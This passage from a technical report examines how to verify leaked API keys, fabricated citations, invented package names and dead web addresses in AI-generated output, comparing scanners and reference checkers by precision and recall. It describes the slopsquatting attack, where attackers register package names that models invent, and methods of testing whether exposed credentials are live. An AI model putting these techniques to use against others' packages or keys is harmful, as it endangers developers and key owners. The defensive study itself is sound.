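| RazorPay | 1,768 | 134 | 8% | 13 |
| Alibaba | 569 | 29 | 5% | 20 |
| Cloudflare | 45,046 | 20 | 0.04% | 2,300 |
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | 0.006% | 16,000 |

The paper's text gives GitHub's rate as 0.0001%, but 119 out of 1.9 million is about 0.006%.

The overall rate of 0.09% is low mostly because the patterns for GitHub and Cloudflare tokens were loose. They produced 99.7% of the candidates that the researchers discarded. Excluding GitHub, 1,629 of 52,564 candidates (3%) were live. Excluding Cloudflare as well, 1,609 of 7,518 (21%) were live. Both companies now issue tokens with recognisable prefixes, so a scanner can check the format of those tokens first and send far fewer strings to the issuer.

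The order of the checks matters because services limit how many requests they accept. At ten requests a second, testing 1.9 million strings takes 53 hours. During later daily checks, Alibaba, RazorPay and Twilio probably blocked the researchers' address. On the first day, the researchers counted 1,405 exposed keys on the websites but could confirm only 1,175 as live. The three services had issued 262 of the original 1,748 live keys, so blocking could explain most of the gap. A verifier that could report only "live" or "revoked" would have recorded the keys it couldn't check as revoked.

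Telegram's unmistakable format, the explanation given in the paper, is probably only part of the reason for its high rate. After the researchers told website owners about the exposed keys, AWS customers revoked 55% of theirs within two weeks, but only one Telegram key stopped working. If Telegram's users rarely revoke keys, more of the keys a scanner finds will be live, however precise the pattern is.

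The researchers say they relied solely on status codes, but that is inconsistent with 64 of the 130 Slack candidates failing. Slack returns 200 even for invalid tokens, so TruffleHog must have read the body of Slack's replies.

### Rejected keys that were once real

A rejection can mean that nobody ever issued the key, that its owner has since revoked it, or that the verifier paired it with the wrong ID. *Keys on Doormats* describes the 2,620 discarded candidates for Stripe, OpenAI, AWS and SendGrid, compared with 841 live keys, as well-formed keys that their owners had already revoked or replaced. If that is right, counting them as false positives would make the scanner's precision look about a quarter of what it was. But nobody can tell a revoked key from a realistic placeholder by the status code, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers did so. Some of the 2,620 were probably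 sample keys.

A few services, such as Slack, have separate error codes for revoked and invalid tokens. Reading the error code gives a verifier more information than the status code alone, but the verifier then has to handle the body of the reply, which may contain personal data if the key works.

The difference doesn't matter to someone deciding which keys to revoke tonight, who can ignore the rejected ones, but it does matter to someone investigating an incident. If an agent prints a database key at ten in the morning and the owner replaces it at noon, a nightly check will reject the key, even though anyone who read the transcript in those two hours could have used it. The rejection makes the case less urgent but doesn't show that no harm was done. The difference also matters in research on memorisation, because a key revoked in 2021 is as good evidence that a model has memorised its training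 data as a key that still works.

Many owners don't revoke exposed keys. Within two weeks of the warnings, the number of exposed keys on the websites had fallen by half, but the number of live keys had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Many owners had removed a key from the page without revoking it, so anyone with an archived copy of the page could still use it. After 172 days, 660 keys still worked. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of the credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked when it retested them in January 2026.

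### Live keys that may be harmless

Some live keys don't need to be secret. Nine of the 40 website owners who explained the cause of an exposure told the researchers the key was safe to publish. One used an AWS key that could only add data to a single stream, and accepted that a stranger might submit junk. But several owners were wrong about their keys' permissions. A developer whose firmware runs in remote controls for drones and toys said an exposed GitHub token could only read public code, then discovered it had full access.

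The researchers also found that the 119 live GitHub tokens together gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token reached 3,496 repositories, while others reached none. These counts are far more useful for setting priorities than a list of live keys, but getting them took more than a status-code check. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's assurance that its researchers never used the credentials to access privileged information. A company can reasonably run this kind of test on its own keys but shouldn't run it on anyone else's.

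GitHub offers customers a milder version, called extended metadata checks, which can show who owns a secret. It announced that it would turn them on from 18 February 2026 for every repository that already used validity checks.

### What GitHub can verify today

GitHub first checked only its own tokens, then added some from AWS, Microsoft, Google and Slack. In July 2025 it added 45 types from more than 30 providers, including keys for the AI services xAI, OpenRouter and Replicate, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning adds validity checks for over 40 secret detectors* (2025). That November, GitHub improved its check for AWS key IDs, so most customers would see alerts change from "unknown" to "valid" or "invalid", according to *Secret scanning updates* (2025).

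Coverage is still patchy. As of November 2026, GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for particular providers, but only some have a validity check. For Anthropic, GitHub can verify ordinary and administrator API keys, but not service-account keys, user keys or session IDs. GitHub can't verify passwords, private keys or database connection strings, because no single issuer could confirm them. The checks run only for paying customers who enable them.

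Companies that write their own patterns for internal keys have to check for themselves whether a key works. In 2026, GitHub's *Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements* introduced a way to record the result by manually marking alerts from those patterns as active or inactive.

These gaps make it risky to treat "not verified" as "not urgent". GitGuardian estimates that teams which prioritise only validated secrets miss 46% of the critical ones, because no automatic check exists for them. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in this estimate, but the problem is real because a database password can be worth more to an attacker than any of the API keys GitHub can check.

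### Keys that code models have produced

A model that writes code can reproduce a key from its training data or invent one in the right format. Early studies tried to tell these apart. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) collected 8,127 suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in places where the original code had contained a credential. Of these, 2,702 passed the study's format filters, and the researchers found 200 of those on GitHub. They tested only three types of key with the issuers, all for sandboxes, where developers can safely try out a service. Two keys worked, and both were examples from Stripe's documentation.

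*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test on five open models. The researchers collected 1,200 public code files that contained one of six types of key, removed the key, and had each model fill it in. Of the 6,000 completions, 2,684 passed filters for format, randomness, repeated patterns and common words. The researchers then tried the keys with the issuers and searched GitHub for those they couldn't confirm that way. They classed 1,076 as real, about 40% of those that passed the filters.

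"Real" here means a key either worked or appeared on GitHub, and the paper doesn't give separate totals. The largest group was Stripe test keys, which can't move real money. A key that had expired and since disappeared from GitHub counted as fake, so the true number of memorised keys is probably higher.

Results for eight further types show how little a correct format proves when a model wrote the string:

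| Type of key | Passed the filters | Real |
|---|---|---|
| AWS access key ID | 39 | 11 |
| Stripe live key | 181 | 47 |
| Google OAuth client secret | 274 | 23 |
| GitHub personal access token | 101 | 0 |
| Flutterwave keys (two types) | 384 | 0 |
| Midtrans sandbox key | 141 | 0 |
| eBay production client ID | 19 | 0 |

Only 81 of these 1,139 strings (7%) were real. For GitHub tokens in the 2021 format, checking the checksum would have identified the invented ones without a request to GitHub. The other types have no public checksum, so a detector has to mask them all, ask the issuer, or accept many false alarms.

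Both studies are dated, since they tested tools from 2023 and 2024. Their prompts also came from files that had contained keys, which makes memorised keys more likely to appear than in ordinary use. *WildCode Revisited* examined actual chatbot conversations, which are closer to everyday use. A classifier reduced the 1,380 conversations with apparent secrets to 209, and manual inspection found real secrets in 111. The user had supplied the secret in 84 of those, leaving at most 27 in which the model was the only source. The study judged the keys by their appearance and did not test whether they worked.

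### Secrets in the output of coding agents

Recent figures on AI-assisted code count detected secrets, most of them never confirmed to be live. GitGuardian found about 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved code changes) in 2025. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. The comparison doesn't prove that the assistant caused the leaks, since agents may make larger commits, or people may use them more often on projects that need many keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that GitGuardian's counts for the previous year are "a vendor measurement, not a census", since they depend on what its detectors cover and how it treats duplicates.

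One of the 2026 figures does show how many secrets were valid. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools. Of these, 2,117 (9%) were valid. The rest could be revoked keys, placeholders or secrets of a type the survey couldn't test.

Scans of public code miss much of what agents leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes how skills, which are add-on instructions for agents, can print a credential to the terminal. The credential then enters the text that the model reads. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that such output may never reach a file that a scanner could later examine, and that no benchmark measures these leaks under realistic conditions.

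For this kind of output, a detector has to act before a key can be verified. It can mask any string that passes the format rule and checksum, then use live verification to decide whether to page someone. That verification has to happen soon, because some credentials are short-lived. GitHub's installation tokens expire after an hour, so a nightly check would reject nearly all of them, including any that an attacker had already used.

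A company that scans its own agents' output can often avoid contacting the issuer. It knows which credentials it has given the agents, so it can store a keyed hash of each one (a fingerprint that nobody can compute without a separate secret) and compare every candidate with that list. The comparison sends nothing outside the company and also covers passwords and internal keys, which GitHub can't verify. It misses keys that a user pasted in or that the model memorised. The detector can ask the user for permission to test a pasted key. The owner of a memorised key is usually a stranger, so it is better to mask the key and report it to the issuer, who can revoke it.

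## Checking whether a cited work exists

A reference contains no secret, so a detector can look it up without the risks of testing a key. Publishers register most scholarly articles in public databases that accept automated queries. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026), which describes a reference checker of the same name, notes that these queries can still disclose part of an unpublished manuscript. Interpreting the results is harder than getting them, because honest authors misspell titles, databases omit real works, and a fabricated reference may contain the title or identifier of a genuine paper.

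### From a reference to an outcome

The procedure below is the one İlter used in the corrected audit of 50 survey papers.

1. Extract the title, authors, year, venue and any identifier, meaning a DOI or the number that arXiv gives each paper. If the manuscript's source files are available, read the bibliography from those, because text taken from a PDF often loses its spaces.
2. Resolve the DOI, fetch the title registered for it, and compare that with the cited title. Do the same for an arXiv number. arXiv's query service returns only a paper's latest title, so compare the title of the first version too.
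3. If neither identifier confirms the reference, search for the work in Crossref, the largest registration agency for scholarly DOIs, and in OpenAlex, an open index that also covers works without a Crossref DOI.
4. If the reference is still unconfirmed, compare its authors with those of the closest record.
5. Record one of seven outcomes and send the doubtful ones to a person.

| Outcome | Meaning | References in the audit |
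|---|---|---|
| Verified | An identifier or a title search led to the cited work | 8,645 |
| Metadata error | The work exists, but its cited identifier fails or belongs to another work | 41 |
| Partial match | The closest title is similar but not close enough | 277 |
| Identifier mismatch | The identifier leads to another work, and a search doesn't find the cited title | 12 |
| Not found | Every lookup finished, and none found a similar title | 37 |
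| Grey literature | A web page, program, dataset or similar item that scholarly indexes often omit | 261 |
| Not checked | A lookup failed, or the entry was too short to search for | 8 |

A program that treats every empty reply as a "no" will report some references as not found when they were never checked. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker on AtomGPT.org that relies on one index, Semantic Scholar. When that service is too busy to answer, the checker can give a reference a score of zero, which labels it "likely hallucinated". Temporary failures probably also explain some of the false positives on *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a test set for reference checkers. Kim and colleagues confirmed that every DOI in the valid references resolved, yet a simple program that only resolves DOIs later flagged 4.3% of those references.

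A working identifier is weak evidence that a cited work exists until the program compares the titles. Tong and colleagues examined 423 faulty references from real manuscripts. They could trace 252 to a real work whose details had been garbled, but could not trace the other 171 to any single work. In both groups, about nine in ten of the arXiv numbers led to an existing paper. The cited title matched that paper's title for 72 of the 73 papers found from traceable references, and for none of the 35 found from untraceable ones.

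A broken identifier doesn't prove much about whether a work exists either. All 41 citations with metadata errors in İlter's audit referred to real works. Of these, 30 had an identifier that belonged to a different paper, five had a DOI that did not resolve, and two had numbers beginning with 10.5555, which the publisher ACM displays as DOIs but has never registered. The dissertation procedure in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* would flag the last seven immediately, though it has examiners review flags by hand before rejecting anything.

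Web searches cover more works than the indexes do, but they also find copies of fabricated references. Tong and colleagues give the example of "A survey on efficient deployment of large language models", whose arXiv number belongs to a paper about search engines. Three of the methods they tested accepted the reference, one because a web page reproduced its title and authors. Their own checker requires a record of the work itself, so a page that only cites the work doesn't count.

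### How similar the titles have to be

Many checkers compare titles by counting the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one title into the other. This count is the Levenshtein distance. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − distance ÷ length of the longer title

For example, one survey in İlter's audit cites "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" but adds "with GPT-4" to the title. The real title has 52 characters, including spaces. If the extra words come at the end, the cited title has 63 characters, the distance is 11, and the similarity is 1 − 11 ÷ 63, or about 83%.

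İlter counts a similarity of 85% or more as a match, 50% to 85% as a partial match, and anything lower as no match. The altered Self-Refine title is therefore a partial match, which a person should examine. The two thresholds are rules of thumb from the first version of the audit, and they can produce false matches or miss real ones.

The titles "Efficient Training of Large Language Models" and "Efficient Pruning of Large Language Models" are 93% similar, although they describe different subjects. To reject such pairs, İlter also requires every substantive word of the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record's title. Conversely, a citation of Abbonato's paper that left out "CheckIfExist:" would score 83% and miss the threshold. To handle this, İlter's program also compares the parts of a title before and after a colon or question mark, if the part has at least three substantive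 words.

The program should compare only the cited title with the record. If it uses the whole reference, the conference name may match a volume of proceedings.

### Comparing the authors

Titles are often the most convincing part of a fabricated reference. Neralla and colleagues ran the AtomGPT checker on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. On average, the titles were 62% similar to those of the closest real papers, but only 8% of the cited authors matched in the references whose author lists the program could read.

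The checker gives the title 60% of the weight in the overall score, the authors 25% and the venue 15%. If it can't read the authors or the venue, it substitutes the title's score, so a reference with a perfect title score and no legible authors or venue gets 100 out of 100. The checker marked six of the 100 fabricated references as verified. All six had title scores above 92, and two had no legible authors. It would be safer to record a missing author list as unchecked and withhold the "verified" label.

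Tong and colleagues do this for every field, which can match, conflict or be missing. Because databases often store incomplete author lists, their checker counts extra names in a reference as an error only if two independent records agree that those people are not authors.

CheckIfExist takes nearly the opposite approach. According to the algorithm in Abbonato's paper, when the first match looks doubtful, the program retrieves the author lists from Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and labels any author missing from at least one of them as potentially fabricated. If one database doesn't contain the paper, every author gets that label. The running program may differ from the published algorithm, but a rule like this would produce many false alarms.

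### How often models invent references

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of the responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in four databases. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated.

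The models had no access to web search, so a chatbot that looks up its sources may do better. Some of the works that were not found may also exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked references from ten models against three databases and found rates of 11.4% to 56.8%. A model with web search then checked 75 of the references that the databases had not confirmed and classified eight as real.

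Even when a model cites a real paper, it may list the wrong authors. Topaz and colleagues found that only 51.7% of the references with a real title and a working identifier had a correct author list. The models usually got the first author right and invented the others, so a checker that compares only first authors would miss most of these errors.

Finished papers contain far fewer fabrications than raw model output, where the 35.3% rate is about 250 times the 0.14% that İlter measured in published surveys. So a checker that works well on a chatbot's answers may be useless for screening journal articles.

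### How a rate of 17% became 0.14%

The 17.0% in İlter's first version, from January 2026, was a share of 5,514 citations extracted from PDF files. For the second version, from November, İlter read the surveys' source files instead and found 13 fabrications, a rate of 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). The correction began when a reader asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of failures.

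One cause was the regular expression for DOIs:

```
10\.\d{4,9}/[-._;()/:A-Za-z0-9]+
```

After the slash, this pattern accepts any run of letters, digits and the listed punctuation marks, and stops at a space. But the PDF extraction had deleted many spaces, so the match often ran into the next words. One result began `10.1145/3544548.3581340.URLhttps:` and went on with the rest of a web address. The DOI system could not resolve it, so the program labelled it a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 citations with supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way, 33 had lost their endings, such as `10.48550/ar`, and five looked like complete arXiv DOIs.

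The corrected program excludes spaces, braces, quotation marks, backslashes and commas from the part after the slash. It also removes any attached text that begins with "URL" or "http" and rejects identifiers that are obviously too short.

Lost spaces also made titles hard to match. İlter could not match 208 of the 939 supposed phantoms to any entry in a source bibliography, and these appear to be pieces of tables, captions and broken lines rather than citations.

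The first version also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. These contained 3,079 references, a third of the total, including nine of the 13 fabrications. The other four were in a paper that the program did read, but they match none of the 5,514 strings it extracted, whether flagged or accepted. The first version apparently extracted none of the fabricated references, so better title matching could not have helped it find them.

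*A Multi-Surface Consistency Audit of Software Citation Metadata* (2026) describes similar mistakes. Some DOIs had web prefixes or image-file endings attached, and some database records stored full names in the surname field, which made correct authors look wrong. The researchers found the surname problem by checking the program's verdicts by hand. Anyone auditing references needs to do the same before publishing a rate.

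İlter's corrected program was far more accurate, but it still couldn't identify fabrications reliably on its own. Its 49 flags included only five of the 13 fabrications. It classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. Catching all 13 therefore required reviewing the partial matches too, for a total of 326 references. At three minutes each, that takes about 16 hours, and only one reference in 25 is a fabrication.

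Most of the 326 references were ordinary works that the program had failed to recognise. İlter found 189 as cited or under a later title, and another 19 that exist but were missing from the indexes. Another 18 were damaged entries, and 79 were blog posts, reports, theses and other grey literature. Four remained unresolved. If all of them were fabrications, the fabrication rate would rise to 0.19%.

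The true rate could also be higher because the program compared authors only for those 326 references. It accepted the 8,645 verified ones by title alone, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would have passed. Such errors are common. Of the 252 faulty references that Tong and colleagues traced to a real work, 185 had mistakes only in the authors. OpenAlex returns author lists, so it would be worth comparing them for every reference.

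### Chimeric references

Nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric, like the REPE citation described earlier. Another chimeric citation attributes ContrastiveMix, a real method, to Lin, Chen and Liu in a long paper on multilingual language understanding. Do, Lee and Hwang published it at the same conference, in a short paper about searching across languages.

A third gives the journal *Patterns* as the source of "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" and lists Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen as authors alongside Schramowski. The real paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* under a different title, and its authors include Schramowski, Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen. The false DOI has the right prefix for *Patterns*, so the reference looks consistent to anyone who doesn't check it.

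Two of the distorted citations carry the correct arXiv number for the real paper. One is the Self-Refine citation, which also has an invented author list. The other cites a paper on CodeMixBench with two extra authors, an altered title and a different conference. A checker that only tests whether the number exists would accept both. Comparing titles exposes the problem, although the titles still partially match.

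Comparing authors was of limited help in finding chimeric references. İlter's second pass picked out 67 references with a similar or identical title but different authors, and only two of them were chimeric. Five other chimeric references had titles so altered that the search missed the real work, so the program had no correct author list to compare. The last two had enough matching authors to pass as variants of a real title.

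Two of the 50 papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications, and 46 had none. In one, the invented co-authors from the CodeMixBench citation reappear on a second reference that matches no known work, and a third reference names "The AI Guy" as its author. The other credits real systems to generic pairs of names such as "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa". İlter thinks this repetition makes independent human slips a less likely explanation but doesn't establish that a model wrote the entries. Still, it gives reviewers good reason to check a paper's whole bibliography by hand once they have confirmed one fabrication.

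### Five checkers on 104 references

Badalova and Mayr tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 by hand and classed the other 33 as problematic. The precision and recall below follow from their counts.

| Checker | Problems found | Genuine references flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% | 97% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% | 94% |
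| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% | 88% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% | 73% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% | 55% |

Four of the five tools were right about half the time when they flagged a reference. RefChecker, which also uses a language model, missed only one problem but flagged half of the genuine references. HalRef did no better than chance, because 31% of the references it flagged were problematic, compared with 32% of all references. These figures are rough because one document supplied 65 of the references and 26 of the problems.

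The precision of about one half comes from a test in which almost a third of the references had something wrong with them, and it would be lower if fewer did. If CheckIfExist had the same error rates on the 9,012 references in İlter's audit, it would find about 12 of the 13 fabrications but also flag some 4,300 other references, so only about one flag in 350 would be right. Checking all the flagged references at three minutes each would take more than 200 hours. If 35% of the references were fabricated, as in the responses of the 2026 models, about half of the flags would be right.

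This is only an illustration. Badalova and Mayr count real works with a wrong venue, DOI or publication status among their "problematic" references, so CheckIfExist may be better or worse at finding complete fabrications than their results suggest. Flagging a real paper with a wrong DOI is a correct detection in their test but would be a false alarm in a search for fabrications, so the actual precision could be even lower.

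### Why developers report better results

People who build reference checkers usually publish much better figures. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested their checker on 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts and reported 75% precision and 95% recall. The checker wrongly flagged 5% of the correct references, compared with 48% for CheckIfExist in the test above.

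Tong and colleagues reran CiteAudit on the same references with different language models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, precision stayed at 75%, but recall fell to 77%. With a smaller open model, precision was only 37% and recall only 48%. Their own checker, CiteAnchor, did better than CiteAudit with both models.

The next table shows what these results would be at a base rate of 0.14%, assuming the detection and false alarm rates stay the same.

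| Checker | Correct references flagged | Faulty references found | Flags for each correct one at 0.14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.9% | 81% | 17 |
| CiteAudit, developers' result | 5.2% | 95% | 39 |
| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 77% | 38 |
| CiteAudit with the smaller open model | 13.1% | 48% | 190 |
| CheckIfExist, tested by Badalova and Mayr | 47.9% | 94% | 350 |

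Even the best of these would be wrong in 16 out of 17 flags on papers like the surveys in İlter's audit. About one in ten flags from İlter's own lookups was correct, but the lookups missed most of the fabrications.

Part of the gap between developers' results and independent ones comes from the test material. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.9% accuracy for a checker that sorts references into exact, slightly wrong and fabricated. For fabrications alone, the checker reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 98.3%. But a language model had produced all the errors by altering real physics references, and a third of the references in the test set were fabricated. Every reference also had the same tidy layout of authors, year, title and link. Badalova and Mayr fed whole PDFs to the checkers that accept them, so mistakes in reading the file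 could cause false alarms.

The genuine references in such tests are also unusually easy to find. Khajavi and colleagues included only works that can be retrieved online, 85% of them from arXiv. For *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues kept a genuine reference only if its title appeared in at least two databases. These choices make the labels reliable, but they exclude the unindexed papers, theses and reports that cause many false alarms in practice.

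Artificial test sets can therefore give a misleading impression of the false positive rate. Shi and colleagues also built a set of 3,586 correct references and 2,500 altered ones. They argue that it resembles real conditions, because GPTZero's checker found 72% of the faulty references in both sets. But the share of correct references that the tools flagged changed dramatically:

| Tool | Correct references flagged, artificial set | Correct references flagged, real manuscripts |
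|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% |
| CiteAudit | 4% | 5% |

A buyer who relied on the artificial set would have chosen GPT-5.2 because it flagged no correct references there, but it would have flagged nearly half of the correct references in real manuscripts.

Some tests don't measure false alarms. The AtomGPT checker flagged 94 of the 100 fabrications from NeurIPS papers, but the test included no genuine references. As Neralla and colleagues acknowledge, a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. The pilot study in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* included 80 unaltered references alongside 20 altered ones. It reports that Claude found all ten of the non-existent works and Gemini found nine, but it doesn't report how many of the 80 unaltered references either model flagged.

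Finally, the studies differ on what a checker should flag. Shi and colleagues call a reference fake if the work doesn't exist or any of its main details are wrong, apart from minor variations. As a result, about 60% of the "fake" references that Tong and colleagues re-examined point to an identifiable real work. *Testing Our Foundations* uses a much narrower definition and doesn't count missing authors or venues as hallucinations if the remaining details are correct. When Kim and colleagues changed how they scored real works with inaccurate details, a different checker ranked first.

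An author correcting a bibliography before submission benefits from the broad definition, since a wrong year or DOI is worth fixing. A conference that rejects papers over invented sources needs the narrow one. If it adopts a checker built for the broad definition, it should ask for a correction when the checker flags a wrong author or venue, and separately verify that each cited work exists.

### A real work that does not support the claim

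A reference can pass every check in this section even if the cited work doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, mention an estimate from a review of medical articles that 11.9% of quotations contained a major error of this kind. That is about 80 times the rate of fabricated references in İlter's surveys, although the two studies cover different fields.

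Liu and colleagues divide such errors into nine types. Some involve a changed number or name, which a program can find if it has the right passage from the source. Others depend on meaning. For example, a study may report that analysing sentiment on Twitter is difficult, and a later paper may cite it as evidence about all social media. Such a citation can still have the correct title, authors and DOI.

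No register records which claims a paper supports, so someone has to read the source, and even specialists may disagree about what is wrong with a citation. When two researchers independently classified 49 altered citations, their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* therefore advises examiners to look up every reference but read the sources for only a sample, starting with those behind the dissertation's central claims.

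## Looking up package names, web addresses and court cases

Models also invent software packages, web addresses and court cases. A detector can look these up too, but a failed lookup is much stronger evidence of invention for packages than for the other two. If a name is missing from the public package index, almost certainly no public package has that name. But a missing web page may have been online last year, and a real court case may be absent from the free databases. A successful lookup can also mislead, because anyone can register a package under a name that models tend to invent.

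### Package names

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that a developer downloads with a command such as `pip install requests`. Python packages come from PyPI and JavaScript packages from npm. If a model suggests a package that doesn't exist, the command fails and the developer loses a little time. But an attacker can upload malicious code under the missing name and wait for another developer to get the same suggestion and install it. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

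In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. Install commands were rare in the output, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code required. They compared the answers with lists of all the names in PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 440,445 (19.7%) were not on the lists. The average rate of unlisted names was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for the open models.

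Those models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are out of date, but another result from the study explains why the attack can work. The researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can find the names that recur by running the same model.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and the open model DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package mentions were invented. Churilov concludes that these models are about as reliable as the best commercial ones of 2024 and that the open model has caught up with the commercial ones. The comparison with 2024 is approximate, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements,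 while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for them.

Smaller open models still do much worse, especially in less common programming languages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters invented 12.6% of the Python packages it mentioned and 44.8% of the Rust packages.

### Real packages that look invented

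Churilov's first results, from a comparison with old lists of package names, were higher, at 4.6% to 6.1%. A later check against the live registries showed that many of the "invented" names were valid. The number of invented mentions across the five models fell from 7,955 to 6,363, so about one flag in five had been wrong or unprovable.

More than half of the removed mentions (906 of 1,592) were correct import statements. A Python program that contains `import cv2` needs the package `opencv-python`, so a detector that looks up "cv2" is searching for the wrong name. Another 299 mentions were of packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the old lists. A live query and a table that translates import names into package names would have prevented about three quarters of the errors.

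A lookup that avoids these mistakes has four steps:

1. Collect names from install commands and import statements, and translate the imported names into package names. Skip modules that come with the language.
2. If the company has its own package index, search that first.
3. Query the public registry. Record 200 as "exists", 404 as "absent" and any other reply as "no answer".
4. If the package exists, fetch its creation date and check whether a malware database lists it.

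Churilov called a package name absent only if two different registry queries agreed that it was missing, on two occasions at least 12 hours apart. That is sensible for a published rate, but a coding assistant can hold back an install command after a single 404, since a false alarm does very little harm.

Private packages cause false alarms because public registries can't confirm that they exist. PyPI returns a 404 for a company's internal package, and the query also reveals the package's name to an outsider. Anyone who learns the name could register it publicly, and a badly configured installer might then download that version instead of the company's.

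Some missing names are harmless because an attacker can't register them. For example, programs written with the Ember framework correctly import `@ember/service`, although npm has no separate package of that name. Only the Ember organisation can register names that begin with `@ember/`.

### When somebody has registered the invented name

A registry hit shows that somebody uploaded something under that name. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, 25 (1.1%) had an owner about six months later. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and some of their owners may be researchers who wanted to keep attackers out.

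Suppose a model invents 5% of the packages it mentions and outsiders have registered 1.1% of the invented names. In 10,000 mentions, about 9,500 real packages and five or six invented ones pass the lookup, so only about one in 1,700 of the names that pass is invented. This average understates the danger, because attackers would choose the names that models repeat most often. Churilov's five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious upload could reach the users of several companies' models.

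Churilov accidentally left a list of these shared names online for six months. Only one of the 104 was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names. The comparison is too small to be very reassuring, since it could only have detected a rise from 1% to at least about 10%.

Models also suggest package names that were once used for malware. Churilov's data includes at least 23 such names, and the registries later removed the malware. For 13 of them, npm replaced it with a placeholder, so a simple lookup still finds a package.

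Further checks can make a hit more informative, but each adds false alarms of its own:

| Extra check | What it catches | Typical false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Creation date | Packages that are newer than the model's training data | New packages that the model found through a web search or the user mentioned |
| Number of downloads | Obscure or very recent uploads | Specialist packages with few users |
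| Owner | Uploads by strangers | Good packages by individuals, and projects that have changed hands |
| Malware database | Known malicious packages and npm's placeholders | Few, but new malware isn't listed yet |
| Approved list | Everything that nobody has reviewed | Every useful package that nobody has reviewed |

The creation date is probably the most useful of these for AI output. A model without web access can't have learned about a package that appeared after its training data ended. If it names one, it has probably invented a name that somebody later registered. The check misses an invented name if an attacker registered it before the training data ended, perhaps after seeing an older model invent it. It can also wrongly flag an older package on PyPI, where the earliest visible upload may be recent because the owner deleted older files.

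Spracklen and colleagues consider lists of approved packages more effective than a plain registry lookup but "blunt and reactive", since someone has to keep them up to date. Maintaining a list seems worthwhile for an agent that installs packages without asking. For a chatbot that only suggests code, a warning about a new or little-used package is enough.

### Web addresses that died and web addresses that never existed

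No register lists all web pages. The domain name system shows whether a site exists, but only the site's own server can tell whether it has a particular page. The server's status code is a good start:

| Reply | Usual meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The server delivered a page | Check that it isn't an error page |
| 301 or 302 | The page has moved | Follow the redirect and check the new page |
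| 403 or 429 | The server refuses automated visitors or has had too many requests | Record "no answer" |
| 404 | The server has no page at this address | Search a web archive |
| 410 | The owner has removed the page | Record "dead", ideally with an archived copy |
| No connection | The site has closed or is temporarily down | Try again later, then search a web archive |

The archive search helps distinguish dead pages from invented ones. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. If it has a copy of a page that now returns a 404, the page once existed, but if it has no copy, the model may have invented the address.

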